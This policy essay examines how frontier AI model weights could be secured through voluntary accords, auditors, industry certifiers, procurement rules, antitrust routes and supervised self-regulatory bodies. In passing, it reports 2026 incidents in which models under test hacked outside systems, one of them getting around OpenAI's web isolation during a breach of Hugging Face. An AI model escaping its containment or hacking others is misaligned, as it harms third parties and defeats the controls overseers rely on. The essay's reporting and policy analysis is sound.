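OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its security work consists of publications and information sharing. A 2024 brief recommended that developers apply established computer-security practices to their AI systems, and in 2025 the members agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities. This work is useful, but the brief's recommendations are voluntary.

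Days before the Forum began, its four founders and three other companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House (Associated Press, *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards*, 2023). They promised to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased model weights from theft. They didn't specify how strong the protection had to be, and nobody outside the companies was responsible for checking it.

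### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a new set of promises called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the accord, according to press reports that Stan (2026) summarized in *‘This is a start’*.

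Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
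4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

In this account, hacking is something a model might do to others. None of the four layers specifically commits a company to prevent theft of its model weights, so the accord seems weaker on that point than the 2023 commitments.

The two problems overlap. Cutting a model off from the internet to stop it from hacking also closes one route a thief could use to send the weights out, but a bribed engineer could still carry them out on a drive.

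The emphasis on model behavior reflects incidents that summer, disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models under test reached outside systems. The companies that signed already had several of the recommended practices in place, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), but these hadn't always worked. For example, the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, got around OpenAI's mechanism for isolating it from the web.

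The fourth layer may be the most valuable. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal safety team can't do much if the executives it warns can overrule it. A board committee gives the team someone else to tell, but this helps only if the committee's members are willing to confront the chief executive.

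Trump called the accord "morally binding," but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Asked about misuse of the models, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could respond. Duball noted that he left out the FTC. The omission matters because the FTC usually acts when an American company breaks a public promise about data security.

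Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it. Both companies rent computing power to other AI companies, so a leading model's weights may be stored in a data center whose owner has made none of these promises.

### Auditors by December 31

The accord had no timetable until December 3, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines the White House published afterward. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance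 by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who doesn't report until 2028.

The standards due in January are also internal, so each company can write its own. One developer's standard might ban internet access during all tests of new models, while another's might allow it as long as the company records the traffic. An auditor could truthfully report that both companies met their standards, even though the first standard was much stricter. Merchants also choose their PCI assessors, but those assessors all use one standard, written by the council that approves them.

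A shared standard for auditors could build on existing work. Deutscher mentions a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025, with input from several prominent AI companies. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

The task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, has its own deadline of February 12, 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. The 120-day period began on October 15, when the task force adopted its charter, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including cybersecurity.

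Emil Michael, a defense official and one of the task force's leaders, is to build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and other problems. This could matter more for protecting weights than anything in the accord, since a theft ought to count as a breach. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action". But the first meeting didn't cover any new laws or rules, so the warning carried no stated penalty.

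### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a separate plan for a joint body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It grew out of a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an organization that would test the most powerful models before release. The Straits Times reported that Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because the organization would need highly paid experts and a lot of computing power.

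The three companies first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They now hope to launch the body on their own by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. Nobody has reported plans for it to set rules on protecting model weights.

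The Authority's power to certify auditors could fill one of the gaps in the accord, but the companies must hire their auditors by December 31, and the Authority may not exist by then. If it starts in 2027, it will have to decide whether to approve auditors that its founders are already paying.

How the Authority would enforce its standards is still undecided. FINRA, its model, can end a broker's career because federal law requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to join. A developer expelled by the Authority, however, could keep training and selling models.

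Membership is another problem for the proposed standards body. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. Two weeks after that report, Zuckerberg's draft became the White House accord, which makes every company responsible for its own technology. Meta, Nvidia and xAI could now argue that the accord's regular meetings are the right place to write standards, and that they don't need to join a body founded by three competitors.

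### RAND's design for an industry certifier

Mitch and colleagues worked out how an industry body focused mainly on security could operate. Their Frontier AI Security Standards Organization would be "voluntary but binding." A developer could choose whether to join, but a member would have to follow the rules to keep its certificate.

The organization would have three committees, for standards, compliance and disputes. The standards would draw on the industry's best practices, and would probably list specific controls while leaving companies some freedom in how to carry them out. A developer would go through five steps:

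1. It registers its model and submits an assessment of its own security.
2. An outside assessor audits it.
3. A committee reviews the results.
4. If the developer passes, its certificate appears in a public registry.
5. Monitoring continues, with incident reports, regular scans for vulnerabilities and periodic new audits.

A developer that falls short would first get a plan for fixing the problem. If it still didn't comply, the organization could suspend or withdraw its certificate and tell the public.

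Much of this resembles PCI DSS, including the questionnaire, the scans and the outside assessor. If developers also chose and paid their assessors, the system would have the same main conflict of interest as the card system. The disputes committee could be an improvement on the card system, where Visa hears appeals against its own decisions. But if the committee were made up of industry representatives, reviewing an audit could reveal a company's weaknesses to its rivals.

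RAND compared this design with three alternatives.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | Low |
| Authorization to sell AI to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-run certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

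Both ratings are medium-low because a company that stays out mainly risks damage to its reputation, so the organization has to keep its rules easy enough to attract members. If the standards committee proposed a control that would slow research by 5 percent, a developer that expected a rival to stay outside would have good reason to vote against it, or to leave if it passed.

Losing the certificate might not hurt much either. A hypothetical developer has $20 billion in yearly sales, keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, and would have to spend $400 million a year to comply. Leaving aside the cost of an actual theft, compliance would pay for itself only if decertification would drive away at least $800 million in sales, or 4 percent of the total. These figures are invented, but they show that the certificate matters only if customers check the registry and are willing to leave.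 The card brands didn't need customers to care, because they could cut a merchant off themselves.

Mitch and colleagues also give reasons why an industry body could do better than its ratings suggest. Companies that helped write the rules may see them as their own and take them more seriously. Developers also know how their systems work, so they may be better than a regulator at judging which controls are worthwhile. For example, RAND's experts disagreed about whether a developer could let only a few dozen people access its weights. A developer's own engineers could say how much research such a limit would stop.

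Developers' expertise is a strong reason to give them a large part in drafting, but a weaker reason to let them make the final decision, since other people may bear most of the harm from a theft.

Certification still looks better than the present arrangements under RAND's ratings. The accord and the task force's planned reporting system most resemble the fourth approach, although the accord adds outside auditors. RAND rates certification higher than that approach on security and compliance and the same on burden, so even someone who opposes government regulation should prefer it if the ratings are right. However, the ratings are judgments about designs that nobody has tried, and a body that certified weak security could give customers false confidence.

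### The dispute over self-regulation

Defenders of self-regulation argue that the companies understand their models and have good reasons to be careful. Trump told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex systems, and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that safety does not conflict with innovation and is the way to earn trust. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

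Others defend the accord as a first step. Zuckerberg called it "a start" that the whole industry could agree on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called it a start, but stressed that it was only a start. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls it "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered.

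PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) criticizes the lack of enforcement, as do other critics. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that the only way to reduce the risks is "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics." Pascal argues that developers make unsafe decisions because they are racing each other while the public bears the consequences. Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation isn't enough for AI.

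Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, agrees that AI needs guardrails but accuses the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The worry is that three large companies could write rules that suit them and that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Giving the Authority real penalties would answer Pascal's objection about enforcement but strengthen Gomez's. A seat for smaller companies on the standards committee would help, and so would requirements that depend on how dangerous a model would be if stolen.

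Huang's argument is strongest where customers can see whether a product is safe. But customers can't see how well a developer guards its model weights, and a theft may harm people other than them. The developers' own warnings also make self-regulation harder to defend. Mitch and colleagues suggest that government-led rules may be warranted if decision-makers believe frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm to society. According to Basu, Anthropic warned in a leaked investor prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

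### NERC before it had legal power

NERC was in a similar position before 2005. It had expert members and written rules but couldn't make utilities obey them. Like the three developers behind the Standards Authority, it had also sought a federal role and failed to get one at first.

In some ways NERC was further along when Congress acted than frontier developers are now. It had a full set of measurable standards, while frontier developers have only RAND's security levels and a draft standard for the highest one. Some western utilities had also agreed to pay fines for breaking certain rules, but nobody has reported a similar promise in the accord or in the plans for the Authority.

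NERC's voluntary standards didn't prevent the 2003 blackout, but investigators could compare the companies' conduct with them, which helped the case for making the standards mandatory. If someone stole a frontier model's weights today, investigators could check whether the developer had followed its own policy, but they would have no common industry standard to hold it to. Developers could change that without a new law by agreeing on a short list of measurable rules, such as a limit on how many people may access the weights and a deadline for reporting a theft.

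## Whether contracts could bind frontier developers

Even with a short list of measurable rules, someone would need the power to punish developers who broke them. Mitch and colleagues doubt that an industry body could do this alone. They write that enforcement of both PCI DSS and NERC's standards depends on powers granted by government, which the AI industry lacks. This is true of NERC, but the card brands penalize and expel merchants under private contracts, and they need government only for the courts that any business relies on. A consortium could therefore bind developers without a new law if it found a gatekeeper with similar power over them.

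### Four tests from the card system

Four things gave the card contracts their force, and each can serve as a test of a possible gatekeeper for AI:

1. It can refuse service, and the refusal hurts.
2. There are few gatekeepers and they act alike, so a company can't escape one by switching to another.
3. It loses money when security fails.
4. It can see whether a company follows the rules.

The card brands easily passed the first two tests. They passed the third mainly because banks owned Visa and Mastercard when the brands wrote PCI DSS. They did worst on the fourth because they judge most merchants from paperwork.

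| Possible gatekeeper | Can refuse service | Few, and act alike | Loses money when security fails | Can see compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip suppliers | Yes, for new chips | Few, but they compete | Hardly | No |
| Cloud hosts | Yes, except to developers with their own data centers | Few, but some are also investors and rivals | Partly, as investors | Partly |
| Insurers | Yes, but a developer can go without | No | Yes, up to the policy limit | Partly, if they inspect |
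| Large business customers | Only their own purchases | No | Hardly | Rarely |
| Federal government as buyer | Only federal purchases | One buyer, many agencies | Yes, but nobody counts the loss | Yes, if it inspects |

No candidate passes all four. Cloud hosts and the federal government come closest.

### Chip suppliers and cloud hosts

Nvidia sells most of the chips that developers use to train and run models. Developers buy new chips constantly, so losing the next shipment would soon hurt them. But Google and Amazon design their own AI chips and rent them out, and AMD sells competing chips. A chip seller also has little reason to police its customers' security. A theft of weights costs Nvidia almost nothing directly, and Nvidia can't tell from a delivered chip how many of the buyer's employees can copy a model.

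Cloud hosts are better placed to enforce a security standard. They run the buildings and networks where the model weights are stored, so they could enforce the physical and network parts fairly well. For example, a host could limit how fast data leaves a customer's servers and notice a large transfer. It couldn't easily check how the developer vets its staff or what happens to copies stored elsewhere.

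The hosts have conflicts of interest. By the end of 2025, Amazon and Google had each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and were renting it computing power, while Google also competed with it. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, hosted much of its work and had agreed to invest in Anthropic. Nvidia had announced plans to invest in both developers. If Google cut off Anthropic over a security failure, Anthropic could say that Google was using the failure as an excuse to hurt a competitor. If Amazon did so, it would damage its own investment.

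A cloud provider that cut off a developer for failing to meet a security standard would also lose a lot of revenue. In November 2025 OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon for computing power, or about $450 million a month on average. Acquirers press their merchants to comply with PCI DSS because Visa penalizes acquirers whose merchants don't, but no company has similar power over Amazon.

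Google, Meta and xAI also run much of their AI in their own data centers, where no outside host can refuse them service. A rule that only cloud hosts enforced would therefore mostly affect Anthropic and OpenAI.

Hosts might be more useful for collecting money than for expelling customers. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes funding a standards body through a charge on compute providers, who would pass the cost on to everyone who uses their computers. Legislation would set the charge, but the proposal uses hosts much as the card brands use acquirers.

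### Insurers and business customers

An insurer that covered the theft of model weights would have a direct financial reason to prevent it. It could send inspectors, demand changes and charge careless developers more. But a developer can choose to go uninsured, and a strict insurer may lose customers to a lenient one.

Insurers can also protect themselves by refusing to cover a risk. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies in its market to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. Insurers may therefore be least willing to cover the most important thefts, those by the state-backed groups that RAND's two highest security levels address.

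Large business customers have leverage over developers but little reason to use it to demand better protection of model weights. A bank that buys an AI service wants its data kept secret and the service kept running. If someone copies the model's weights, the developer still has the original and the bank's service continues. Some customers might leave because they no longer trust the developer, but each controls only its own purchases. Few have the access or expertise to inspect a developer's defenses.

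### The federal government as a buyer

The federal government has a strong interest in keeping model weights away from foreign intelligence services, and it can put security conditions in its contracts. It is unlikely to require a license for AI development soon. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 explicitly rejected the idea that security requires such licensing, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

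Mitch and colleagues designed a purchasing scheme called SecureAI that could start without an act of Congress. The White House budget office would issue the policy, and federal purchasing rules would put it into contracts. An enlarged version of FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for government use, would run the scheme.

SecureAI would close a loophole that lets developers sell to the government without applying the full set of security controls where they build their models. Agencies already use some frontier models this way, through approved cloud services. Officials would first set a security level based on how agencies plan to use the model. The developer would then hire an accredited assessor and submit a security plan. An authorization might last two years, with regular scans, incident reports and a new assessment after a major model update. A developer that failed to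 fix a problem could lose the right to take on new federal work, or lose its authorization.

| SecureAI level | Examples of the data the model would handle | Protection required |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Personnel and financial records | SL1 to SL3 |
| Moderate | Law enforcement and critical infrastructure data | SL4 |
| High | Secret and Top Secret intelligence and military data | SL5 |

These levels make sense for protecting the government's work from a tampered model. They are less suited to preventing theft, because they depend on what data an agency puts into the model and not on what a thief could do with the weights. A developer that sold a very dangerous model only for personnel work would stay in the lowest level. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 wasn't yet possible, so a strict reading of the top level would shut every developer out of Top Secret work, though officials would more likely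 grant exceptions.

Federal contracts may also be too small to pay for the security they require. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The hypothetical developer in the previous section spent $400 million a year on compliance and kept half of each extra dollar of sales as profit. Even if it received $200 million in one year, its $100 million profit would cover only a quarter of that cost. The gap is large, though federal spending on AI has probably grown since those awards, and a federal authorization might also attract private customers.

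### The Pentagon's certification program

The Defense Department's existing Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) shows how hard such conditions are to keep in place. It requires contractors to demonstrate that they protect sensitive government information. The first phase relies largely on self-assessments. The second would have required many contractors to pass an outside assessment, starting on November 10, 2026.

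On July 13 the department suspended the second phase. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, reports that self-assessments would stay. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) says government research had suggested the rule would drive many companies out of defense work, and reports a cost to small businesses of more than $7 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*, reports that officials also cited a shortage of assessors.

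Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard. But over half of the more than 1,100 responses the department received from contractors supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The department's current information chief, Kirsten Davies, wanted the program to depend less on assessments at a single point in time, a weakness that card assessments share. In late October a task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

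The cost argument is weak for frontier developers, which are few and spend billions on computing. The shortage of assessors could affect them, but the government could inspect half a dozen companies itself. Mitch and colleagues also expect that having so few developers will allow closer oversight than other industries get.

Self-assessment also carries more legal risk under a federal contract than under PCI DSS. Rahaman and colleagues found no direct legal penalty for lying on the PCI DSS questionnaire. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Justice Department regularly settled in 2025 with contractors that had accepted federal cybersecurity terms and not met them.

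### Section 1513

Congress has asked for something closer to a security standard for model weights. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Defense Department to write a framework for the physical and computer security of the AI systems it acquires, and to put the requirements into its contracts. The law lists model weights among the things to protect, and lists theft and insider threats among the risks. The strictest requirements, meant for the most capable systems, must provide protection similar to what the government's own national security systems have.

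Section 1513 also covers companies that store or host AI systems under a contract with the department. If the Pentagon hired Microsoft to host another company's model, Microsoft would also have to meet the security terms, and it would have a reason to put matching terms in its contract with the developer. This arrangement would be the closest thing in AI to the card industry's chain of contracts, with the government in the role that Visa has there.

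The law has several weaknesses. It covers only systems that the department acquires, along with the weights, code and data behind them, so a developer's newest model could be far more capable than those systems and still fall outside the law. The department must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development, which gives developers an argument against expensive controls. Congress also told the department to build on existing programs where feasible, including CMMC, whose outside assessments are now on hold.

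Congress set no deadline for the framework itself, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* points out. It required only a progress report by June 16, 2026. After that date passed, the question was what the framework would do, according to the Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets*. CMMC is a discouraging comparison because it grew out of the defense act for 2020, and its second phase was due to start almost seven years later.

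The government also uses its buying power for other purposes. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use emergency powers against Anthropic because the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). According to Mondaq, a later presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A developer with excellent security could therefore lose its federal business over an unrelated dispute, which makes that business a weaker reason to invest in security. The Pentagon also may not want to drop a model it depends on if the developer fails an audit.

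### When competitors refuse together

A private gatekeeper would have to deal with antitrust law. An American company can generally choose its own customers, but competitors take a much bigger legal risk if they agree to refuse someone (a "group boycott"). Amazon could probably stop hosting developers without a security certificate on its own. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to do so, a developer they turned away could argue that Google had helped to shut out a competitor.

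Expelling a member from a consortium is not automatically illegal. In a 1985 case about a cooperative of office-supply retailers that had expelled a member, the Supreme Court ruled that courts should look at the actual effects on competition unless the group has market power or controls something that businesses need in order to compete. A consortium's legal risk would therefore grow with its power to bind developers. The risk would be low if nobody cared about its certificate, but the consortium would face a serious case if it could cut a developer off from computing power.

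The card brands reduce this risk by enforcing their common standard separately. Cloud hosts could likewise share a standard but each make their own decisions about customers. They would have to keep those decisions out of the consortium's meetings, or a court might infer an agreement.

Good intentions aren't a complete defense to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society said protected the public from unsafe work. A contribution to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that this ruling may prevent antitrust agencies from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all. A consortium would do better to argue that its rules are narrow, open to every developer on the same terms, and good for competition because they let customers compare security.

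In 2026 most of the public argument was about a different kind of cooperation, an agreement to slow AI development. A lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of coordinating a slowdown (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption to coordinate one. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026).

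A security standard restricts competition much less than an agreement to delay new models does. Two developers can both limit access to their weights and still compete to release better products. But some of the same companies would write the standard, and the same suspicious officials would review it.

### Guidance, exemptions and the Defense Production Act

Most of the antitrust experts in the Chamber's survey opposed an exemption for coordinated slowdowns but thought guidance would help. One believed a standard-setting organization could deal with safety within existing law. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

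Several of the experts recommended a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A consortium could submit its standard and expulsion procedure before using either. The letter wouldn't stop an expelled developer from suing, but it would probably reassure cautious lawyers.

Members of Congress have proposed going further. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. In the House, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) would protect companies that share information or help each other against AI security risks, including certain thefts of model weights. In July, House members from both parties followed with a separate bill on sharing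 information about frontier AI risks, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (AIP, 2026).

Latta's text would help a consortium write a standard but do little to help it enforce one. Developers could tell each other how thieves got in and lend each other security staff, but the protection for this sharing explicitly doesn't permit boycotts. A second clause covers coordination to delay or limit the release, deployment or use of AI, if the companies notify the government first. The ban on boycotts doesn't mention that clause, so cloud hosts might argue that the clause covers a joint refusal to run a poorly protected model. They would have to prove good faith in court, and the Justice Department or the FTC could ask a judge to stop them.

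Thomas suggests a route that needs no new law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies that Mercatus Center researchers say would normally conflict with antitrust law. Thomas proposes that the president sponsor an agreement among AI developers to form an early version of a self-regulatory organization. The organization would write testing guidelines and submit them to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for approval. Agencies could then choose to buy only from developers that followed the approved guidelines.

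The proposal is more promising than either an antitrust shield or a gatekeeper alone because it combines the two, and the same structure could also be used for rules on protecting model weights. The government already uses voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act. The Justice Department's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026) records its approval of an updated agreement for an Energy Department consortium. Most of the act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, but the section on voluntary agreements has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

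The agreement would still be voluntary, so a developer could stay out and give up its federal sales. The Attorney General would also have to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. An administration that accuses the leading developers of trying to shield themselves from competition may be reluctant to make that finding.

### A theft without a price

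Even a gatekeeper that passed all four tests would have to decide how much to charge a careless developer. In the earlier example, Mastercard could bill a retailer $7.3 million for a million exposed cards because the cost of replacing a card is known and each fraudulent purchase is for a specific amount. There are no such figures for stolen model weights, and the developer's training costs don't show how much a theft would harm other people.

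Little is known about the right price, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of having its weights stolen, and a theft has a 1 percent chance of leading to $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion per theft, or $20 million a year. If the chance that a theft leads to such damage is 10 percent instead, the expected damage is $200 million a year. There is no record of past thefts from which to choose between these estimates, but the choice determines what the standard should require. A control that costs $50 million a year and halves the chance of theft would prevent $10 million of expected damage a year in the first case and $100 million in the second.

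Insurers could price smaller losses, such as the cost of an investigation, but they can't price a catastrophe that has never happened, and they would sell coverage only up to a limit. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957. Under the Price-Anderson Act and its later amendments, reactor owners must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, and the law caps their total liability. Lawmakers set the amounts because insurers weren't willing to cover the full risk.

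Lawsuits could make a developer pay damages after a cyberattack, but only up to the value of what it owns. The victim would have to show that the attacker used a stolen model, that the developer had guarded it carelessly, and that this carelessness let the thief in. A written standard would help the victim show carelessness. American courts treat an industry's normal practice as evidence of reasonable care, so the victim could cite the standard even against a developer that never joined the consortium. Showing that the attacker used a stolen model would be much harder, since an attack may not reveal which model was used.

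A consortium could avoid the valuation problem by requiring each member to deposit a fixed sum, say $200 million, which it would forfeit if someone stole its weights. Courts are more willing to enforce an agreed sum when the real loss is hard to estimate, provided the sum is a reasonable forecast of it. But the forecast normally concerns harm to the other party to the contract, and most victims of a theft would not be parties.

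The deposit would also give a developer a $200 million incentive to hide a theft that outsiders might never notice. It would be safer to charge members for failures that an inspector can find, such as giving too many people access to the weights, and to make the charge for hiding a theft much larger than any charge for suffering one.

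## Whether a statute could bind frontier developers

Congress could give an industry body a power over frontier developers that no chip supplier, cloud host or customer has. Section 215 gave an industry body this kind of power over the grid, and several proposals would do something similar for AI through a self-regulatory organization. A private body would write and enforce the rules, membership would be compulsory, and a federal agency would supervise. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have neither compulsory membership nor federal supervision.

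### Proposals for a supervised industry body

In an article for the think tank CEPA, cybersecurity policy adviser Christopher Covino proposed a system for AI modeled directly on the electric grid's. An industry body, perhaps built from the Frontier Model Forum, would write and enforce standards for AI developers. A technically competent federal agency would approve the standards and request new ones. Covino expected developers to prefer the status quo but thought they might eventually accept self-regulation as the lesser of two evils.

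In April, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposed a more detailed design modeled on FINRA. The design also started from the Frontier Model Forum, and it gave every member company a seat on the board. By July, Thomas had changed the board so that member companies would elect a limited number of industry governors, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. The supervisor would be a new agency in the Commerce Department, built around part of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing center.

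Google's June 2026 policy framework adopted the FINRA structure, and Hassabis's July proposal also called for federal supervision. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator modeled on FINRA. The regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA.

| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Who approves them | Who can rewrite them | Who punishes |
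|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covino | An industry body | A federal agency | The industry body, at the agency's request | The industry body |
| Thomas (July) | The body's technical staff, then its board | A new Commerce agency | The agency, within limits | The body for lesser violations, the agency for major ones |
| Google and Hassabis | An industry-funded body | A federal supervisor | Unclear | Unclear |
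| Bessent plan | A regulator modeled on FINRA | Presumably the SEC | Unclear | Unclear |

The gaps in the last column are a problem for anyone who wants binding rules. Thomas found that the earlier proposals agreed on the need for standards but didn't explain who would check compliance or what would happen when a developer disputed a finding. Under Thomas's proposal, the body's own staff would audit developers, and a developer could appeal a finding to the board, then to the agency, and then to a federal court.

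Thomas's main protection against industry control is the independent governors, but it is a thin one. The eight independents could outvote the six industry governors to pass a strict rule on access to model weights, but if one independent sided with the companies, the vote would be tied. Thomas would also require each new independent governor to win majority support from the industry governors, so that companies respect the people who judge them. That would let the companies keep out candidates they expected to be strict.

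### Who can rewrite a rule

Suppose the supervising agency orders a rule limiting how many employees may have access to a model's weights, and the industry body proposes a limit of 5,000. An agency with FERC's powers could reject that limit and order another attempt, but it couldn't set its own. An agency with the SEC's powers could, because the law lets the SEC "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of the bodies it supervises.

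Thomas argues that FERC can order NERC to propose a standard but can't impose consequences if the response is inadequate. That somewhat understates FERC's power, since Section 215 also lets it take action against NERC for disobeying an order. After FERC complained, NERC gave its board ways to act despite an unfavorable ballot, and it met FERC's 90-day deadline for the physical security standard. But FERC still has to get every standard from NERC.

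Thomas would combine the two systems. The agency could ask the industry body for a rule by a legal deadline and write its own if the body failed to deliver an adequate one. Companies would have a good reason to propose something reasonable on time. Thomas expects that without that threat, an industry body would write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop.

An administration in a dispute with one developer could abuse the power to rewrite security rules by changing one to hurt that company. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervisor will be under political control. Thomas would therefore confine the agency's edits to subjects listed in the statute, require it to give reasons, and let courts review disputes.

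### What courts allow private bodies to do

The Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give to private parties. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a coal law that let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court accepted this arrangement because the boards were subordinate to the commission. The constitutionality of industry self-regulation still depends on whether the private body is subordinate to a government agency.

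The main recent test is a 2020 law in which Congress let a private authority write and enforce national safety and anti-doping rules for horse racing under the FTC. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the law down in 2022, partly because the FTC could check whether the authority's rules fit the statute but couldn't change them. Congress responded within weeks by giving the FTC that power.

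Two other appeals courts upheld the amended law. The Fifth Circuit accepted the new rulemaking system in 2024 but rejected the enforcement system, because the private authority could investigate and punish before the FTC reviewed the case. On June 30, 2025, the Supreme Court set aside all three rulings and told the courts to reconsider. Days earlier it had upheld a telephone subsidy program in which a private company does the calculations and a federal agency makes the decisions. That ruling favors supervised private bodies, but the company in that case only gave advice, while an AI regulator would also punish violations.

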